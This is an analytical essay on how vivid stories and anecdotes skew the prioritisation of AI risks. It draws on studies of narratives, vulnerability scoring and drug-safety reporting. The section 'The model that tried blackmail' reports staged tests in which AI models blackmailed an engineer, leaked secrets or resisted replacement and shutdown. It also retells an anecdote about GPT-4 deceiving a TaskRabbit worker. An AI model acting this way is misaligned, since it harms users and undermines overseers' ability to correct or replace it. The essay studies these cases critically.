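Good-story bias could therefore distort the order of systemic risks even if the list included no consumer harms. A rogue AI makes a better film than a slow decline in people's ability to check whether something is true. An academic interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* made a similar complaint about books on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). The academic said the books' thought experiments are vivid and easy to discuss, but that this doesn't show where the greatest risk lies.

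*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) was deliberately written as a story about a catastrophic risk. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems speed up AI research and then surpass people at every task. One of its two endings is disastrous. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the team's material in an engaging style, and the team credits Alexander with "the fun parts".

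The team chose this format because they thought that claims about the future were often too vague, and that working through a whole scenario helped them notice questions they would otherwise have missed. Concrete predictions also let other people check later who was right. These reasons don't depend on readers finding the scenario likely. But Alexander, in *Introducing AI 2027*, also hoped that it would make the team's timeline "feel plausible", or at least get critics to argue about specifics.

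Alexander described the scenario as roughly 80th percentile fast, which means the team thought AI would probably develop more slowly. Many readers seem to have missed this. In November 2025 the team added a note "to prevent misunderstandings", explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year for human-level AI but their median estimates were later.

The predictions turned out to be easy to check. In early 2026 the same team reported in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) that progress on the things they could measure had been about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. They later moved their forecasts slightly earlier in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and were somewhat more confident in them. Nobody could have graded a vague warning this way, so the format let readers who came back for the results correct any exaggeration.

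It is less clear whether the story made anyone overestimate the risk. It reached important readers, including US Vice President JD Vance, who claims to have read it, according to 80,000 Hours' *The AI 2027 scenario and what it means*. But Trippenbach and colleagues argue that most people dismiss the scenario as unrealistic because they have a poor sense of exponential growth. If so, the detail could have made the risk seem less likely to the public. Nobody appears to have settled this by giving one group the scenario and another a dry summary of the same forecast.

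### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Critics of extinction warnings often worry that the warnings distract people from the harm AI is already doing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the US and the UK between February and June 2024. Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate problems such as bias and misinformation, others read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so they would all sound alike.

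The table shows how the extinction headlines changed people's ratings compared with the control group. The researchers tested dozens of hypotheses, so they adjusted their results for the higher chance of a fluke.

| Rating | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI could cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | not reported | +0.25 |
| AI could cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | not reported | +0.12 (not significant) |
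| Immediate harms are likely (1 to 10) | not reported | +0.36 (not significant) | +0.07 (not significant) |
| Immediate harms would have a large impact (1 to 10) | not reported | −0.42 (borderline) | +0.11 (not significant) |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about extinction without consistently making them less worried about present harms. The only sign that the headlines distracted people from present harms was the −0.42, which just missed significance and didn't appear again in the larger third experiment. In that experiment, participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

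This is good evidence against the critics' worry, but the worry about triage is the opposite, that stories of present harm draw attention away from systemic risks. Hoes and Gilardi's data could help test this, because the people who read about immediate problems also rated existential risks, but the analysis concentrates on the effect of the extinction headlines.

The experiments also measured concern, which isn't limited the way working hours are, so a participant can rate both kinds of risk higher. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, an essay that cites the study, argues that people who worry about one AI risk usually worry about others too. Even if that is true of the public, a triage team still has to choose which findings to act on first.

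These headlines had no named victim or plot, so a longer story about a catastrophe might have had a stronger effect on either kind of concern.

### A disaster in your own kitchen

Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The As-If Machine*, used a much more vivid method. Their system asks about a person's life, invents the start of an event that affects them, and suggests phrases as the person writes the rest. Participants spent six or seven minutes using it. In the first experiment, with 1,007 people, they imagined waiting 14 months to see a medical specialist because of cuts to research training. In the second, with 894 people, they imagined a cyberattack on satellites disrupting an ordinary day.

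One comparison group read an expert-written story on the same topic. Another used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. Everyone then rated how close the issue felt to their own lives and answered policy questions, such as how much the government should spend. The table gives the advantage of the personalised stories in standard deviations.

| Topic | Compared with | Felt closeness | Policy support |
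|---|---|---|---|
| Science funding | Expert-written story | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Science funding | Unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| Satellite security | Expert-written story | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Satellite security | Unrelated writing | 0.90 | 0.67 |

Personalised stories reliably made both risks feel closer, but they clearly changed policy support only for satellites. Ashkinaze and colleagues think this is because people already had opinions about science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage. In the science funding experiment, support rose among people who knew little about the topic and hardly changed among the rest.

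This suggests that a personalised story would have less effect on an experienced reviewer than on a legislator hearing about a risk for the first time. But even an experienced reviewer may have no settled opinion about a completely new kind of finding.

The ordinary stories had surprisingly little effect. Subtracting one row of the table from another suggests that the expert-written satellite story raised policy support by only about 0.13 standard deviations compared with unrelated writing. The science story, about a girl whose cancer was cured, did no better than unrelated writing. Most accounts of AI catastrophe resemble these stories more than they resemble a story set in the reader's own kitchen.

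Detail also gave people something to argue with. In the science experiment, the 14-month wait was the second most common theme both in comments about what had worked and in comments about what hadn't. Implausibility was the most common complaint about the satellite stories, and one participant called theirs "a bit too doomsday to be believable", yet those stories changed policy support the most. Some people also became absorbed in their own predicament and lost sight of the policy. Similarly, a reviewer who reads about a catastrophe through one person's story could become alarmed without learning what to fix.

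None of this shows distortion. Participants learned things as they wrote, such as how many everyday services depend on satellites, and might reasonably have changed their minds. The researchers also asked their questions immediately afterwards and didn't ask anyone to choose between two risks. The study does show a fairly easy way to make an abstract risk feel urgent, and Ashkinaze and colleagues warn that it could work for invented risks too.

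### Which messages move people?

In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues showed 1,063 Americans sets of four short messages about AI and asked which would be most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition. The 18 messages covered six themes. Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction were in the middle, and those about existential risk came last.

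This is only weak evidence that concrete harms have an advantage, because the messages differed in subject as well as vividness. People might care more about jobs because they expect AI to affect jobs, which would be reasonable if the evidence points that way. The one message that the paper describes as storytelling did so badly that it pulled down the average for its whole theme. It was about someone who had found AI a good therapist until it made them "doubt what's even real anymore". Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that the theme matters more than the way a message presents it, which counts against any theory that relies on vividness.

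The researchers also had a campaigning purpose, and two of them work for the Seismic Foundation, which had already published research on which audiences to target. Their numbers can still be accurate, but they tested only three messages per theme and chose those messages themselves. A better-written extinction message might have scored higher. The method also compares messages only with each other, so a message that came last may still have had an effect.

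These results and the As-If Machine suggest that abstract risks start at a disadvantage with the public, and that a story can reduce that disadvantage only if it is about the reader.

### The model that tried blackmail

Researchers can also turn an abstract risk into a story by staging it. In 2025 Anthropic tested its model Claude Opus 4 in a simulated company. Emails in the test showed that the engineer about to replace the model was having an affair, and the model often threatened to expose it. Willison called this one of the most entertaining details in Anthropic's report on the model, and wasn't surprised that the media loved it.

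That June, Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* described similar tests of 16 models from several companies. The researchers gave the models harmless business goals, but set up scenarios in which only harmful behaviour would let them achieve those goals or avoid replacement. Models from every developer blackmailed someone, leaked secrets or did something similar in at least some cases. Anthropic hadn't seen evidence of this in real use. Nolan (2025) covered the results for *Fortune* under a headline that began "Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate".

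That headline combines a story with a statistic, the highest rate for any model in a situation designed to make blackmail tempting. This isn't a base rate. The yearly harm would also depend on how often such situations arise, which the tests don't measure. Suppose people have a billion conversations with a model each week, and it attempts blackmail in 96% of those that resemble the test. It would attempt blackmail 96 times a week if one conversation in ten million resembles the test, but only about five times a year if one in ten billion does.

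In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) at the UK's AI Security Institute think research like this has a wider problem. They compare studies of "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its developers don't want, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Washoe, a chimpanzee, famously saw a swan and signed "water bird". Researchers collected moments like this without checking how often an ape would produce a good phrase by chance. When the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange with another chimpanzee, Nim, he found that the trainers had unconsciously prompted the signs.

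Summerfield and colleagues' best AI example is the story that GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, supposedly pretended to be blind while trying to hire a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a test that keeps out bots. The story later appeared in a *New York Times* article about how AI could destroy humanity. Accounts often leave out that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and had done the browsing, because the model couldn't. Leaving out these details inflates an abstract risk by making the model's behaviour look more independent.

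The complaint about anecdotes applies less to the blackmail tests, because Anthropic ran them many times and counted the results. Summerfield and colleagues object more to the design, which put the model under pressure and blocked other ways of reaching its goal. They also suspect that much of the alarm over studies like this comes from the plot. A model that wavers between finishing its task and obeying an order to shut down sounds menacing. Nobody would worry if conflicting instructions made it waver between recommending two desserts, though the result would be formally similar.

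That comparison comes close to showing distortion, but the two results have different stakes. Developers train models to accept being shut down but not to prefer a particular dessert, so only the shutdown result reveals a failure of safety training. A fairer test would present the same shutdown result to some reviewers as a dramatic story and to others as a row in a table.

Researchers who do this kind of work reply that a single demonstration can prove something is possible. One of the people behind the blackmail tests accepted that anecdotes can't show how likely a behaviour is, but argued that this wasn't always the aim. If a company claims its model always follows certain rules, one clear violation refutes the claim, however contrived the situation. The same researcher said that Anthropic had been open about the artificial set-up and that scientists often can't predict which result the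 press will focus on.

Both sides can be right. Like any well-documented case, a successful demonstration raises the probability that a finding is real but is weak evidence of how much harm it does each year. In the version of the earlier example where B's fix averts only 10% of the harm, B scores 6 and A, which has a named victim, scores 9.5, so A should go first. A staged demonstration that raised B's probability of being real from 0.3 to 0.5 would raise its score to 10 and put it first. That change would be correct if the demonstration justified the 0.5, but it would be distortion if a dull report of the same test would have left the reviewer at 0.3.

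Staging a risk can also make it easier to fix. A 2026 follow-up on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes its case studies as "concrete anchor points for otherwise-abstract threat models". Once researchers have seen an agent alter records or hide a code change, they can measure similar failures and build safeguards. The follow-up also reports that Anthropic has made substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. The publicity may have helped, but a company has an obvious reason to fix its most famous failure first. Doing well on those tests also doesn't guarantee good behaviour in situations that nobody has staged.

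### A researcher who resigns

A story about an abstract risk can also feature a real person. Suppose a researcher resigned from an AI company and warned that its models could cause a catastrophe. Nobody would have been hurt, but the story would have a recognisable person who had given up a job over the danger.

Quitting would be evidence of sincerity, but a sincere researcher can still be wrong. But the researcher might have seen evidence inside the company that outsiders hadn't. Before moving any finding up the list, a reviewer would need to know which findings, if any, had led the researcher to leave.

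## What keeps stories useful without letting them set the order?

Stories can be evidence, so a triage team needs ways to learn from a victim's account without letting it determine the ranking. Researchers have tested several methods, and drug regulators have long dealt with a similar problem.

### Drawing the statistic

Fagerlin, Wang and Ubel (2005), in *Reducing the influence of anecdotal reasoning on people's health care decisions*, asked prospective jurors in Philadelphia and travellers at a Detroit airport to imagine that they had angina, a heart condition, and to choose between bypass surgery and balloon angioplasty. Everyone saw the cure rate for each treatment and read stories from imaginary patients. The share of success stories matched the cure rates for some people but not for others.

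When the cure rates appeared in ordinary prose, 41% of people chose bypass surgery after reading stories that matched the rates, but only 20% did after reading stories that didn't. Among people who also got a quiz and a pictograph, which shows a rate as rows of small pictures, the figures were 38% and 44%, a difference that could easily be chance. A second study tested the two aids separately. The quiz made almost no difference to the share choosing bypass (27% with it and 28% without), while the pictograph raised it from 27% to 40%.

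Pictographs don't always work this well. Jaramillo and colleagues also showed trial results as icons, but the story of how the headache treatment failed Jamie still lowered people's opinion of it.

Dot pictures are also harder to draw for safety findings. In the earlier invented example, finding A (the chatbot harm with a named victim) would get 40 dots for its yearly injuries and finding B (the abstract test result) would get 2,000. That would badly exaggerate B, because B has only a 30% chance of being real and its fix would avert only a fifth of the harm. A fairer picture would show the yearly injuries that a week of work could avert, with 9.5 dots for A and 12 for B. Dot pictures aren't useful when a risk might injure 100 people or 20,000.

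### Arguing with the story

In Wainberg's experiment with managers, a more scientific outlook reduced the influence of anecdotes. A related study by Wainberg and two colleagues, which Giberson describes in *When Stories Compete with Statistics for Attention, Stories Win*, also tried prompting people to think of counterarguments. Both aids helped in accounting decisions where an anecdote contradicted better statistics.

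Counterarguments take little effort to produce, but people can object to almost anything, including a true warning. State legislators raised many objections to Jason's story without any prompting. A team that argues only against the findings with stories will also introduce a new bias in favour of those without, so it should write down the best objection to each finding. For A, that might be that the victim was already in crisis before using the chatbot, and for B, that the test prompts look nothing like real conversations.

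### Comparing findings side by side

Kogut and Ritov's donors stopped favouring a single identified child when they could also see the appeal for the group. Some evidence from outside the laboratory supports this. Visitors to the crowdfunding site GoFundMe see many appeals at once, and Meier found in *Compassion for all* that appeals for larger groups of victims raised more money there. Meier adjusted for each campaign's category and description, but larger groups may also raise more because they have more friends to share the appeal.

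A team has to collect findings before it can compare them, so an urgent one may have to wait for the next meeting. Comparing every pair also quickly becomes impractical, since 30 findings make 435 pairs. A team could instead compare each new finding with a few older ones whose scores are settled.

### What a rubric can and can't fix

A severity rubric sets a finding's priority using written criteria. A detailed example from software security is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Reviewers answer eight questions about a flaw, such as whether an attacker needs a password, and a fixed formula turns the answers into a score from 0 to 10. A rubric should reduce the influence of vivid stories, because Betsch and colleagues found that stories had less influence on people who judged probability before they judged risk.

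But reviewers still have to answer the questions. *Narratives Mislead* (Feng, Li and Zhang, 2026) describes a report that a website let people change an account's email address without entering a password. Huntr, a platform that pays people to find flaws in AI software, published a score of 8.1 for the flaw, but its score in the US national vulnerability database was 3.5. Huntr's score was based on the assumption that an attacker could take over the account, which the person reporting the flaw had not claimed.

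The two organisations disagreed on three of the four reports that Feng and colleagues examined this way. Four reports are too few to estimate how often this happens, and Feng and colleagues point out that no benchmark records how much independent assessors disagree about the same report. Agreement among the expert reviewers of MIT's AI incidents was only 0.31, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Training may help but doesn't solve the problem. The two people who labelled news articles for *BAIT* had a detailed codebook and two rounds of practice, and their average agreement on whether an article contained a given trigger was 0.53. For identifiable victims it was 0.62.

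Feng and colleagues suggest changing the report instead of the scale. Their form has separate fields for what the evidence showed, what the attacker gained and what nobody has established. A fourth field quotes the reporter's claims about what could happen next, and reviewers don't score it. This keeps the story without letting phrases like "could lead to" raise the score.

The form would need to change for chatbot injuries. The logs record what the chatbot wrote, but the claim that it caused a death often comes from the reporter. If reviewers never scored that claim, they would ignore the most serious part of the report. Instead, they could give the claim a probability and adjust it as they investigate.

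A rubric can also push scores upwards. Scorers can justify a high score with one plausible way for things to go badly, but to justify a low score they have to rule out everything worse. Reporters who earn more for severe flaws also learn from the rubric which answers to exaggerate.

### How drug regulators count stories

A report of a suspected drug side effect is much like an AI incident report. *Evaluation of link between COVID-19 adjacent spike in hydroxychloroquine use* quotes a description of each report in the US drug database as "a story, sometimes only a rumor", although many reports together can reflect reality. Regulators therefore start by checking whether one drug has an unusually large share of reports about a particular side effect, not how upsetting any one report is.

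A common measure is the proportional reporting ratio (PRR):

PRR = [a ÷ (a + b)] ÷ [c ÷ (c + d)]

The letters stand for the numbers of reports in this table, which uses invented figures.

| | Reports of the side effect | Other reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug under review | a = 12 | b = 988 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | c = 300 | d = 99,700 | 100,000 |

The side effect makes up 1.2% of reports for the drug and 0.3% of reports for all other drugs, so the PRR is 4. Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues (2024), in *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, list the usual thresholds for a closer look: at least three reports, a PRR of at least 2 and a chi-square of at least 4. Chi-square measures how poorly chance alone would explain the difference, and here it is about 23. *A Real-World Pharmacovigilance Analysis of the Safety Profiles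 Associated with Anti-MRSA Agents* uses the same thresholds and corrects for testing many combinations of drugs and side effects, some of which will look alarming by chance.

A PRR describes what people report, so a PRR of 4 doesn't mean that the drug makes the side effect four times as likely. Cutroneo and colleagues complain that researchers often misread the ratio as a measure of risk. Passing the thresholds only leads to an investigation, in which reviewers carefully read the individual accounts for that drug. These can reveal a patient's medical history, when the symptoms began and what tests doctors ran, which helps reviewers judge whether the drug was the cause.

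The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) recommends fixing the criteria in advance as far as possible and documenting each decision. It also warns that if a threshold is too low, false alarms take up time that reviewers need for real ones, and if it is too high, reviewers find real side effects late or never. The guideline has separate methods for "designated medical events", which Cutroneo and colleagues describe as serious reactions that are rare but often caused by drugs when they do occur, such as a dangerous disturbance of the heart's rhythm.

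### When publicity produces the reports

This system can still favour vivid harms, because news stories lead people to file reports. In 2017, New Zealand's drug-buying agency switched 45,000 patients to a different generic version of the antidepressant venlafaxine. Newspapers covered some patients' complaints in early 2018, and the country's most-watched television news programme ran four items between September and November, several with patient interviews.

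In *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding*, MacKrill, Gamble and Petrie (2020) counted about six reports of side effects a month before any coverage, 26 during the newspaper stories and 79 during the television items. Reports of suicidal thoughts, which the television items had mentioned, rose from 0.4 a month to 24.

MacKrill and colleagues attribute much of this to the nocebo effect, in which people experience or notice symptoms because they expect them. They think television had more influence because viewers could identify with the patients. Its larger audience could be another reason.

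Dividing by the total number of reports doesn't remove the problem. The European Medicines Agency notes that ratios are less sensitive to general publicity about a product, because all kinds of reports increase together. But in New Zealand, suicidal thoughts rose from about one for every 15 reports to nearly one for every three. In the invented example, if a news story prompted 30 more reports of the side effect, the drug would have 42 in 1,030 and its PRR would rise from 4 to 13.6, even if nobody else had been hurt.

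Some of the extra reports could describe real harm that would otherwise have gone unrecorded. MacKrill and colleagues cite estimates that national databases receive reports of fewer than 10% of side effects. Publicity can therefore make a count both more complete and more biased. Even without coverage, people may report striking events more readily than subtle ones. *Real-world pharmacovigilance analysis of adverse events*, a study of antidepressants in young people, gives suicidality as an example of a striking event.

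### A count for AI

The same ratio could work for chatbots. A regulator would compare the share of one chatbot's reports that involve self-harm with the share for all other chatbots. This would require a shared database, common categories for harms, and the exact version of each model. Forms like FLARE-AI could collect much of what the database would need, but Longpre and colleagues found little sign that companies share the reports they receive.

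The ratio has a serious weakness here because it only shows which products differ from the rest. If safeguards in every chatbot weakened equally in long conversations, each would have a ratio of about 1 and none would look unusual.

AI companies can look directly at how people use their products, which drug regulators usually can't do. A company could take a random sample of conversations in which users mention suicide and have trained reviewers check the replies. Suppose they checked 10,000 conversations and found dangerous replies in 20, or 0.2%. If 1.2 million people had one such conversation each week, about 2,400 of them would get a dangerous reply each week. A famous case could still prompt the company to take the sample, but the extra complaints it generated wouldn't change the result.

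The right denominator depends on the question. To learn how often the chatbot fails people in crisis, the company needs the number of conversations with people in crisis. To learn whether long conversations are worse, it needs separate totals by length. To compare teenagers with adults, it needs reliable ages. For an abstract finding like B, it needs to know how often real use resembles the test. None of these totals shows how many dangerous replies led to an injury, because somebody would have to find out what happened to the users, which raises privacy problems.

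Any rule that waits for a number of reports would neglect systemic risks, since a catastrophe that hasn't happened generates no reports. These risks need a route like the one for designated medical events. A company could agree in advance on a list of test results that always get a review, even if nobody has complained. The capability thresholds in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* already do this for a few severe risks.

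### Could a language model sort the queue?

A language model might help keep stories from changing the order, because it can apply the same instructions to thousands of reports. In *Narrative over Numbers*, Raiyan (2026) tested 16 models for the identifiable victim effect. Each model had an imaginary $5 and read about either a named victim or a large group described with statistics.

On average, the models gave 7% more to the named victim, but the amount varied greatly between models. The table's last column shows what would happen to finding A if a model inflated the finding's score by the same percentage.

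| Model | Average gift, named victim | Average gift, statistics | A's score (B scores 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 models | $4.06 | $3.79 | 10.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | $4.72 | $3.12 | 14.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | $4.36 | $3.18 | 13.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $5.00 | $4.13 | 11.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $2.95 | $3.00 | 9.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | $3.27 | $3.95 | 7.9 |

The choice of model could therefore decide which finding goes first. These percentages are only a rough guide, for the same reasons as with human donors. Some models may also have learned about the original Rokia experiment in training, and models released since then could behave differently.

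The gap also depended on the instructions. Models that weren't asked to reason gave the named victim 17 cents more than the statistical victims. When Raiyan told them to think step by step, the gap grew to 42 cents. Telling them to reason about lives saved per dollar eliminated the gap, mostly because they gave more to the statistical victims. Human donors who deliberated had instead given less to Rokia. Explaining the bias to the models widened the gap. They gave the named victim just as much as before and the statistical victims less, even though they could nearly always describe the bias correctly when asked.

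Raiyan concludes that showing models both appeals together roughly halved the effect. But dividing one budget between the two appeals is the closest of these tasks to triage, and when models had to do that, they still gave $2.47 to the named victim and $1.28 to the fund for the others.

*Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (Liu, 2026) measured a different bias, the tendency to think that victims are more moral than other people. Five models rated the character of a student whose classmate had borrowed her iPad and either returned it or broken it. The breakage raised human ratings by 0.5 points on a nine-point scale, one model's ratings by the same amount, and the other four models' ratings by 0.7 to 1.9 points. This doesn't show that those models would move the victim's case up a queue, because they could think better of her without giving her case higher priority.

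Models also respond to details about how a person came to need help. In *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026), 14 models divided $10,000 among people asking for money for rent, medical bills or education. People whose trouble had an outside cause, such as a layoff, got $469 more on average than people who had brought it on themselves, such as by quitting a job. People who blamed something stigmatised, such as drinking, got another $691 less, unless they had started to put it right. Lukk had no human comparison for these appeals, and some donors would defend such judgements. But the same judgements would make little sense in triaging safety findings, because a fix protects future users whatever the first victim did.

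Names had much smaller effects, which depended on the format. When it was obvious that appeals differed only in the person's race or gender, models nearly always split the money equally. When the appeals also differed in other ways, the average gap by race grew from $36 to $121. A company that tested its sorting model on two copies of a report, with only the victim's name changed, could therefore get a falsely reassuring result. It would do better to hide the two versions among ordinary reports.

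*Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) found that mentioning some clinically irrelevant facts about a patient moved a model's urgency rating in the same direction whether the wording was positive or negative.

Models have also had difficulty rating severity from written accounts. Feng and colleagues tested eight older models, including GPT-4o, on 240 software vulnerability reports. With the best prompts, the models chose the right severity level for just under half of the reports, whereas always answering "medium" would have been right for 39%. Most of the prompts led to more overestimates than underestimates. When the prompt included a worked example, no model recognised more than one of the 25 low-severity reports.

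How much models inflated a report's score depended partly on how people had written the report, because models treated harm that might follow as harm that had happened. Uneven inflation can change the order. A much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, made this mistake with the email flaw and scored it 6.1. It scored the same report 4.2 in Feng and colleagues' form. An earlier version of the form included an explicit statement that nobody had claimed an account takeover, and the score fell to 2.4. A dry summary can distort a ranking too, and its writer may not notice.

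Models could also mark the persuasive passages and leave the ranking to people. *BAIT* tested six models on nine kinds of bias trigger in news articles. Its main measure, F1, combines the share of real triggers a model finds with the share of its answers that are right, and a perfect score is 1. After seeing ten examples, the models scored 0.64 to 0.69 at naming the triggers an article contained, not far below the 0.75 for two trained people compared with each other. At finding the actual passages, the best model scored 0.22 and the people 0.50. The models averaged only 0.09 for passages about identifiable victims, though only seven of the 50 articles had any. A model could warn a reviewer that a report might be relying on a victim's story, but it couldn't be trusted to cut the right sentences.

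A sorting model also needs to be able to abstain. *PSEBench* (2026), a benchmark for sorting reports of harm to hospital patients, includes cases with missing facts and cases where the model should abstain. "We don't know yet" may be the most useful answer in a safety queue, if somebody then investigates.

### The warning that comes before the count

Every remedy described so far could lead people to overlook a real problem. A pictograph leaves out whatever nobody has measured, and a determined critic can explain away any single case. Rules that require more reports before anyone acts are the most dangerous, because reports arrive slowly.

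Suppose finding A's chatbot injures 40 people a year, and people report only 6% of the injuries, which is one estimate of the reporting rate for drug side effects. The company would receive 2.4 reports a year. If it waited for three, the usual minimum in drug safety, it would wait about 15 months on average, and 50 people would be injured in that time. The fix averts half the harm, so acting at once could have spared 25 of them.

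Most alarming reports won't be like this one. But even if only one in ten were, checking each one straight away would prevent 2.5 injuries per report on average. That would easily justify a day or two of someone's time, but not two weeks on a fix for every alarming report. A single story can therefore be enough to start a quick check, but the finding's place in the queue depends on the evidence from that check. The same should apply to a warning without a victim, such as the OpenAI testers' feeling in 2025 that a model was slightly off.

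Quick checks also take time, and a campaign or a news story could produce hundreds of reports in a week. A team could group reports of the same problem and check each group once, so that a problem doesn't get extra attention because of publicity.

A team could also reopen a random sample of the reports it has dismissed. If it had dismissed 1,000 reports and found two real problems in a sample of 100, it could estimate that it had missed about 20 in all. The estimate would be rough, but without it the team couldn't tell whether it was dismissing only false alarms or real problems too.
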